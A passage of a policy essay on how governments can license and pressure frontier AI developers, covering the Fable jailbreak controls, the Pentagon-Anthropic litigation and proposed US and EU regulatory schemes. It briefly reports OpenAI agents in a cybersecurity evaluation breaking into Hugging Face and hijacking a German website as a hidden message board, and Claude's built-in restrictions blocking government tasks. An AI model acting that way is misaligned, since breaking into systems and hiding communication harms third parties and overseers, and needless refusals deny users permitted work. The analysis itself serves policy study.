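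It is much more doubtful that the classifier reduced harm. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws Fable had identified. Every model it tried, including Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. An attacker who lost this use of Fable could therefore have used another model. When the new classifier blocks a request, the system even passes it to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws.

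These comparisons come from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in minimising the problem, but the letter contained no evidence against them. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the Center's researchers thought highly of safeguards that another part of the department had found inadequate.

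The new classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Suppose people send Fable a million coding requests a day, and 100 of them use the technique. The classifier would stop at least 99 of those, but if it also wrongly stops one harmless request in 200, it would interrupt about 5,000 harmless requests a day. Those interruptions would be worth it if the 99 requests were likely to lead to break-ins, but not if the same people could get the same help from Haiku.

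The letter did not set out a case for the controls, but one is easy to make. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable has the same underlying abilities, and only its safeguards kept the public from using them. Within three days of the launch, officials had a report of a way around one of those safeguards, and they could not rule out that someone would extend the technique to something worse. The harm from an attack on a hospital or a power grid would also be harder to make up for than a few weeks without a chatbot.

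That is a reasonable argument for a short pause while experts examine a report, but a weaker one for a general standard, because Anthropic warned at Fable's launch that somebody would find jailbreaks, and it suspects that no company can prevent them all. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. The scale could give officials a published threshold for acting, although the companies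 writing it will want that threshold to be high.

Anthropic's commitments on access are hard to attribute to the controls. American officials had already been testing the company's models before release for nearly two years. They, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch. The executive order had asked developers for early access ten days before the letter. The controls may have made Anthropic offer more than it had planned, but it described the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and all of the commitments are voluntary.

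Anthropic argued in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in statute that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It complained that the letter met none of those conditions.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

At the administration's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. It released the model more widely after the government cleared it.

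In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models. Until then Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar scheme called Daybreak. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases, according to ChinaTechNews' copy of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the change as a shift of power from technology companies to the government.

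The denial is hard to reconcile with the Mythos 5 case. Anthropic wrote that the model returned to American organisations after "the US government's approval on June 26", and that it was still coordinating with officials about other partners after the controls had ended. For GPT-5.6 the denial may be accurate in a narrow sense, because no known legal order bound OpenAI and it could legally have refused the request. But American developers have known since June that the Commerce Department can take a model off the market in an afternoon, which makes them more likely to agree to such requests.

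Adam Conner calls the result "de facto licensing" in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare. He means government approval that works like a licence although no statute creates one. The term fits Mythos 5 well, because the company needed permission and officials decided who could use the model. It fits GPT-5.6 less well, because outsiders don't know what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. Under a statutory licence, the company would at least have known what it had to prove, how long officials could take and where it could appeal.

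A limited preview could improve safety by giving defenders time to repair software. Measuring the benefit would require a count of the flaws defenders found and fixed before the wider release, and no such count is public. OpenAI already had Daybreak, so it might have staged the release without a request. The GPT-5.6 preview is therefore a plausible case of safety leverage, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

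The framework meant to govern such arrangements was due on 1 August. An official said it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for its publication. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that big companies had read it, but officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

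The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote in mid-October. He listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, such as which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, the British institute that helped test Fable could lose its early access to American models.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them and so stay below the threshold. That reason does not justify secrecy about deadlines, conditions for early access or ways to appeal.

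Only large companies have read the framework, which gives them an unfair advantage. There is no documented case of officials using it to reward loyalty or punish critics, but its secrecy makes this harder to rule out.

### The 2025 order on "woke AI"

The government's behaviour as a customer gives clearer evidence about politics. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

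Many people would accept both principles as written, but the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as the ideology to keep out and leaves officials to judge which answers are neutral. Unlike the letter to Anthropic, the order is therefore about the content of answers.

The order applies only to what the government buys. A developer could sell agencies a neutral version and leave its public chatbot alone, or decline to sell to them. The worry is that a company will find it cheaper to keep one version for everyone and adjust it to suit the government. OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of political bias in their models later in 2025, but they had other reasons to work on the problem. There is no good evidence that either changed its public model's political answers because of the order.

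### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Six months later the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, was in a contract dispute with Anthropic. The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

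On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats seem inconsistent, because together they imply that the company is both dangerous and indispensable.

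Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation came on 3 March. Agencies with no military role, including the Treasury and the housing finance regulator, also stopped using Anthropic's products.

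This reverses the pattern that supporters of licensing hope for. The company wanted limits that it justified as safety measures, and the government used its power to try to remove them. Officials also had a safety argument, that soldiers who depend on a system need to know it will work. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. He defended the officials' view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that a supplier of critical technology makes operations uncertain when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

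### What the courts made of the speech claim

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under one of them. Each court had to decide whether the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She relied heavily on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, which was the government's only written analysis of the risk. According to the memorandum, the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The usage limits had been in place for two years, and in that time the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance. The record contained no reference to a supply-chain risk until the dispute had become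 public. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memorandum, Michael told Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

Lin also found no substance in Michael's technical argument that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely abandoned the claim.

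The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion had harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. In passages that Eugene Volokh, a law professor, quotes in Reason, the majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding and the Pentagon had kept buying from it. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only when the company refused the contract term. The majority concluded that Hegseth's post, "for all its flourishes", was about that refusal.

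The majority also saw a real operational risk. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Lin had given such incidents less weight. One involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had resolved the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the military operation.

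Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the ground that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the First Amendment. In the passages quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from the technology trade association CCIA, she read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who sabotage systems by deception. The majority held that motive did not matter. Henderson warned that this reading makes a contractor a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

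One judge found retaliation for speech, two did not, and one gave no opinion. The timing fits either account, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and a refusal of the contract term. Hegseth had tied the penalty to the contract in his ultimatum two days earlier, which supports the majority, but Michael listed the company's behaviour in the press among the reasons in his memorandum, which supports Lin.

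The breadth of the penalties is more revealing, because a contract dispute explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude but not why a housing regulator had to, or why an aircraft manufacturer could not use Claude for its payroll. Only Lin ruled on those wider bans, because the case in Washington concerned the Pentagon's own supply chain. The Pentagon's own ban might have happened even if Anthropic had kept quiet, but the wider bans were announced in posts that attacked the company's ideology, and they meet the test for political control.

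### Procurement power and licensing power

A government uses procurement power when it refuses to buy a product. The seller loses one very large customer but can still sell to everybody else. If the government refuses the seller a licence instead, the seller loses every customer in that government's territory. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and her ruling does not stop it from doing so.

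Hegseth's ban on dealings between Anthropic and military contractors went beyond procurement, because it would have controlled trade between private companies even for work unconnected to the armed forces. Lin called this sovereign rather than contractual power and found that Hegseth had no authority for it. Anthropic expected the measures as a whole to cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. A purchasing decision on that scale begins to have the force of a licence, even though anyone else could still use Claude.

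The June controls came closer to a licensing power, since they removed two commercial models from the whole market. There is no documented political motive for them. Officials acted on a specific technical report, lifted the controls within three weeks, and also asked OpenAI to limit its new model. In April, two months after Trump's post, White House officials were discussing cooperation with Anthropic on an earlier Mythos model. Still, the administration had publicly attacked Anthropic in February, and in June it was able to shut down the company's best products with a letter that gave no details and could have looked the same if the motive had been political.

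In briefs supporting Anthropic, trade associations told Lin that their members worried about similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that the Pentagon's actions discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks. Both groups were interested parties describing what might happen. No developer is known to have changed a chatbot's political answers, or dropped a safety limit, to avoid being treated as Anthropic was.

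The appeals court's decision is not yet final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, members of Congress have proposed bills that would give a federal regulator statutory power to block dangerous models.

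## What a licence could make frontier developers do

In early December 2026 the United States still had no statutory licence for frontier AI, but Congress had three serious proposals to regulate it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licence in the full sense, because developers could not release an advanced model until the government had approved it. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let them release models without approval. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

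Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would require the government to get a court order to block a model. The European Union already imposes duties on frontier developers. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants separate licences for data centres, training and applications. Several of these designs apply only above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

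| Design | What it covers | Main duty | Who decides | Strongest sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | Get approval first | Commerce Department, relying on private verifiers | No release |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Publish and follow a safety framework | Private verifiers, or the commerce secretary in an emergency | Suspension, fines, prosecution |
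| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Release and internal use of frontier models | Meet government standards | Commerce Department | Emergency halt, civil penalties |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Hire an outside evaluator | A federal court | Order blocking the model |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | European Commission | Recall, fines |
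| ControlAI's proposal | Data centres, training runs and applications | Get a licence for each | Independent national regulator | Loss of licence, deletion of the system, prosecution |

### Approval before release

In September, Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). He announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

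Under an approval rule, the developer has to wait until the government acts, while under the other designs the government has to act in time to stop a release. This matters most when the agency is short of staff. Suppose five developers each finish six models a year, and a team of testers needs six weeks per model. Two teams can test about 17 of the 30. With an approval rule, the other 13 wait in a queue, or the agency passes some of them after a quick look. Without one, all 13 can reach the public untested.

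How much a requirement of this kind constrains developers therefore depends on the capacity of the agency enforcing it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this argument about a similar proposal. It also questions the plan to build a private industry of assessors from scratch, because there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine and government testers could be faster and more independent. Both the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act nevertheless rely on private organisations.

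### Release unless the government steps in

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's first version of the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July text had three tiers of developer, which Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes:

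- Any company that had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- If it also had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, it would register, publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.
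- If its revenue was above $5 billion and its spending at least $10 billion, it would also have to keep an independent verification organisation, with access to its unredacted records at any time.

In this scheme the government licenses the verifiers, not the developers. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* defends this arrangement by arguing that technical standards written into law would go out of date, while specialists can keep up with the industry. But a verifier has a reason to be lenient if its customer can replace it. The July text responds with government licences for verifiers, a ban on material misstatements and yearly reports to Congress on the verifiers' independence.

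The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a very open question to give a private contractor. A model that might help cure a disease and might also help cause an epidemic could pass or fail depending on how the contractor weighed the two.

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the commerce secretary, who could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding. A risk would count as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and involved weapons, serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control. This narrow definition would exclude Grok's sexualised images and rude answers about a president,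 so it gives officials little room to use the emergency power against content.

Ordinary violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and violations of an emergency order up to $10 million a day. For a company with annual sales of $10 billion, the maximum fines for a year-long violation would be about 4 percent of sales for an ordinary violation and 37 percent for violating an emergency order, a penalty few companies would ignore.

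The July version would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) had made a similar complaint about the larger draft behind the act, calling it the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law. California, New York and Illinois have laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of the three current federal proposals would override stronger state laws. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that a separate Senate draft would have overridden them, let the government block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care on AI companies.

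### Government testers inside the company

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents the Act as a minimum standard that states could build on, with civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. A fuller discussion draft followed, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

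Under the draft, government staff would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The most far-reaching provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or the inputs it uses. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

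These demands are much harder to meet than a request for a form or a local office. A developer that had to slow its research would give up part of its lead over rivals, and companies have not conceded anything comparable under any register-or-be-blocked rule. The bill's weakness is that most measures would take 18 months to start, although the emergency power would start almost immediately. A developer might release several generations of models in those 18 months.

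An order to stop a model also works only if its developer can stop it. A bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

### Anthropic's draft and the burden of proof

Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, the Commerce Department could block a model only by showing a federal court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or outside evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports a complaint from Nathan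 Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

Under the draft, officials would have had to persuade a judge that Amazon's jailbreak threatened a catastrophe before they could take Fable 5 offline in June. They would probably have lost, because Anthropic had found that weaker models could do the same work, and customers would have kept the model. In a case like Fable's, that would have been better than the June order. The result would be much worse if officials had early but incomplete evidence of a real danger, because they would have to prove their case before anyone had finished the tests.

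Anthropic's draft would let outside evaluators certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Bullock expects the evaluators would compete to sell the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

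### The European Union's duties

Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10²⁵ operations in training, or of learning that it will. The company does not have to wait for permission. The law then presumes that the model carries systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market, though the company may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold the same way because of its abilities or number of users.

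A provider of such a model must test it, including with deliberate attacks, and must reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it offers the model. The representative keeps the technical documents, answers the authorities, and must end the arrangement if the provider breaks its duties.

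These obligations have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents and access, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is not known to have ordered a recall, so the effect of threatening one is still unknown.

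The EU law and the American state laws have much in common, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such a rule makes a company write down what it will do and lets the state hold the company to that plan. It has less effect on a developer that writes a weak plan and follows it, unless a regulator can reject the plan.

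### Licences by stage, or rules for the company

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences. Developers would need the first to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and would have to submit plans for reducing risks and for shutting the system down. Cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need the second, and would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. The third would cover applications built on a licensed model, and would be granted automatically if the application did not make the model significantly more capable. The regulator could also prohibit systems that surpass human intelligence, escape their assigned environment or develop other AI systems.

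The data-centre threshold is low enough that about 100 Nvidia H100 chips reach it. At full speed, those chips would need more than three years to perform the 10²⁵ operations that require a training licence. The regulator would learn about a cluster long before the cluster could produce a frontier model, but it would also have to license many universities and ordinary businesses.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose applying rules to companies instead of models. A rule might cover any company whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds a threshold, which in the United States would mean five to ten firms. Some of the risk has little to do with any single model, since a company may store valuable research secrets carelessly or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. They do not take a position on which duties such a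 company should have, so the spending threshold would suit either a light reporting rule or a strict licence.

The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. A developer must first exceed the compute threshold, and its revenue and spending then determine how much more it must do.

### Where a licence could bind

**Chips and data centres.** The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands have the most control over chips. American companies design the leading ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds machines that TSMC needs. Once the chips are running, the country where the data centre stands can inspect it. A frontier data centre is hard to hide because 100,000 H100s, with their servers and cooling, use around 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Smuggled chips escape this control, as do older chips and those China makes for itself. In December members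 of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of the company's chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. According to Hashim and colleagues, Huang said he had been unaware of it.

**Training.** Only the states that host a developer's staff and computers can supervise a training run. Those 100,000 chips, working at a realistic 40 percent of their top speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. A developer could use a tenth as many for ten months and attract less attention, but it would fall behind its rivals. A model's abilities are also hardest to judge during training, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, so a training licence has to rely on plans, security and limits instead of test results. It would not cover runs below the threshold or developers abroad.

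Any country where a developer has customers can set conditions for releasing a model there, so most governments will start with release conditions. The developer's home state can stop a release everywhere, while an importing country can only close its own market. Its ban won't stop users with VPNs, customers of unofficial resellers or anyone who has already downloaded the model.

**Cloud hosting and customers.** Many users of the largest open-weight models have to rent servers to run them. Even if a country has no power over a model's developer, it could require companies that rent out servers on its territory to check their customers, refuse to host dangerous models and report suspicious use. This makes hosting one of the few points of control over a foreign open-weight model. But customers can rent servers in another country, and small models don't need rented servers.

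### Why a release licence misses internal use

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it. During that time, the model may write the company's software, run its experiments or take part in security tests. A licence required only for release would not cover these uses.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They harmed another company even though they were not working for a customer. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes an earlier episode in May, when OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and used it as a message board for each other. Irwin quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew about the hijacking for weeks without making it public.

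A release licence could make this problem worse. If approval takes six months, a developer with a powerful new model may spend those months using it internally, where it can help build the next one. The delay would reduce the risk of customers misusing the model but prolong the risk from the model's own actions.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act partly covers this gap. It would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use and let the secretary suspend that use. The SAFE AI Act draft goes further by requiring tests before internal deployment. The EU's duties mostly apply to models that reach the market, and the EU act's preamble excludes a company's purely internal use if it is not essential to a product or service and does not affect people's rights.

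Supervising internal use would require far more access than supervising a release. Inspectors would need to know which models were running, what they could connect to and what had gone wrong. They could sample logs, watch tests or interview staff, but they would have to do it inside the company. Only the developer's home state could insist on that access. Indonesia could ask OpenAI for it, but OpenAI would probably give up the Indonesian market rather than let foreign inspectors in.

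### A home state and a small importing market

The bargaining model gives a rough idea of the difference in leverage. Suppose a developer has worldwide sales of 100, of which a small country accounts for 2, and serious testing and better safeguards would cost it 10, including the cost of the precedent. If the chance of a lasting block is 60 percent and 30 percent of use would continue despite it, the developer's expected loss from the threat is 0.6 × 0.7 × 2, or 0.84. That may be enough to make the developer file a form or provide a phone number, but 12 such countries would have to act together to get the testing and safeguards.

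On the same assumptions, a developer that refused to comply in a market worth 20 could expect to lose 8.4, which is still less than compliance would cost. If it also faces a 60 percent chance of a fine of 3 percent of its worldwide sales, the expected loss rises by 1.8 to 10.2, and compliance becomes slightly cheaper than refusal. The EU is roughly this kind of market, though its real share of any developer's sales may be quite different.

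A home state can stop all of a developer's sales. If those sales are worth 100 and the safeguards cost 10, a developer that sees a 20 percent chance of the state using this power faces an expected loss of 20 and does better to adopt the safeguards. If it thinks the chance is only 5 percent, the expected loss is 5 and it does better to refuse.

A home state's leverage therefore depends mostly on whether it is willing to act. The state taxes the developer, uses its models and wants it to beat foreign competitors, so it has reasons to hold back. A small importing country has fewer reasons to hold back but much less power. The Fable order showed in June that Washington was willing to act at least once. Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This requirement will test safety leverage better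 than a registration form, provided the auditors find problems and the companies fix them.

Countries that import AI models also benefit from the safety measures a developer's home state requires. If the United States made OpenAI train a model to refuse to help with biological weapons, Indonesians would get the safer model too. But Indonesia would have no say in which dangers the United States chose to address.

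### Can a state enforce a licence?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2023 that malicious developers would ignore a licence. In their AI as Normal Technology essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they accepted that governments might monitor data centres, but predicted that this surveillance would have to become increasingly intrusive as training got cheaper. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open models, had cost less than $1 million to train. An image classifier of fixed quality had become 44 times cheaper to train between 2012 and 2019.

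They were right that costs would fall, but the rate in their example, forty-four times in seven years or about 1.7 times a year, now looks slow. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that improved algorithms alone now cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, and with hardware prices unchanged, a model that costs $100 million to train today could cost under $1 million in about two years and seven months. More companies, universities and criminals could then afford to train one than any regulator could watch.

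The argument is much weaker against a licence for the current frontier. An unlicensed developer cannot build the newest kind of model in secret if it takes enough power for a small city. Kapoor and Narayanan allowed that a licence for only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought it would gain a few years at most. The arithmetic above supports that estimate. Those years could still be valuable if hospitals used them to repair their software or laboratories used them to develop vaccines. If nobody used the time, the licence would only postpone the harm.

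### Open-weight models and developers abroad

The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best American ones. A licence that made American developers add a safeguard would therefore protect the public only until an open model without it reached the same ability. If that took eight months, a bank that needed three months to fix its systems would have time, but an electricity company with 20-year-old equipment might not. The lag would have to be measured separately for each danger, because an open model might catch up in programming well before it caught up in biology.

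A licensing agency could refuse to let a developer publish a model's weights. This decision would be unusually important because nobody can reverse publication. A recall order from the European Commission could take a closed model out of use, but it could not remove the copies of an open model that others have downloaded.

The United States could refuse permission to publish model weights only to developers under its jurisdiction. DeepSeek is in China, whose approval system lets developers publish weights for the rest of the world. The United States could order American hosts not to run a model published abroad, and could try to limit its developer's supply of chips. These measures would hinder foreign companies that need cheap, reliable service more than they would hinder a spy agency with its own servers.

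Opponents of licensing also worry that it would give China the lead in AI. That risk depends on how long licensing delays American developers. If they are eight months ahead, a two-week inspection would use up a small part of the lead, while a six-month approval process would use up most of it. Some safeguards cause hardly any delay, because a company can protect its models from theft or report incidents while it continues training. The objection is therefore strongest against long approval queues and limits on growth, and weak against security rules. Better security could even preserve the lead, since a rival that stole a model would catch up at once.

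### Thresholds that algorithms undercut

A compute threshold is meant to identify the models most likely to be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise it using the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. The model improved by spending more time on each question, so its abilities depended on the computing power used after training as well as during it. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, though it was almost certainly below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

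The law would also have to specify how to count the operations. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, and the law would have to say whether that work counted. A failed run that restarts halfway might count once or twice. Two states with the same threshold could therefore count the same model differently, and a developer would have a reason to prefer whichever method kept its model below the threshold.

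On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Those models would not have been "frontier models" under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, so the secretary's emergency power, which covers only frontier models, would not have applied to them however dangerous they were. The text would have let officials raise the threshold, but Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower it.

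A lower threshold would help for a while. Suppose lawmakers set it at a tenth of the computing power that a dangerous ability requires today. If that requirement falls sixfold each year, the requirement will drop below the threshold in about 15 months. The SAFE AI Act's main measures would take effect after 18 months, when the requirement would have fallen to about a fifteenth of today's level.

This makes a fixed compute threshold inadequate as the only trigger. A legislature could instead select companies by what they spend, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, or let the regulator add models because of their abilities, as the EU does. A small but very capable company could escape a spending test, and an ability test depends on someone testing a model before they know that it needs to be tested. Using both would leave fewer gaps. Compute could still serve as an early warning, because a developer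 knows how much it plans to use before it starts training.

### Licensing a danger that nobody can measure well

Guha and colleagues doubted in 2023 that a regulator could set a good safety standard for a general-purpose model, and the problem remains. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but finding no danger is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the next user may prompt it more cleverly.

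Even a perfect test result can only put an upper limit on how often a model will give dangerous help. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get such help and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If people later make a million similar attempts, up to about 3,000 could succeed. To bring that figure down to 30, testers would need about 100,000 failures in a row. These estimates also assume that the model behaves with the public as it did with the testers. Irwin reports that GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor than OpenAI's earlier models, which makes that assumption harder to check.

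An agency could not honestly certify that a frontier model was safe, but it could still check many useful things without measuring the danger exactly. Inspectors can try to steal a model's weights, time how long the company takes to shut a system down, or compare incident reports with internal logs. They can count the people on a safety team, which would have been worth doing at xAI before Grok began producing images that undressed people. They can also reject a model that fails a test.

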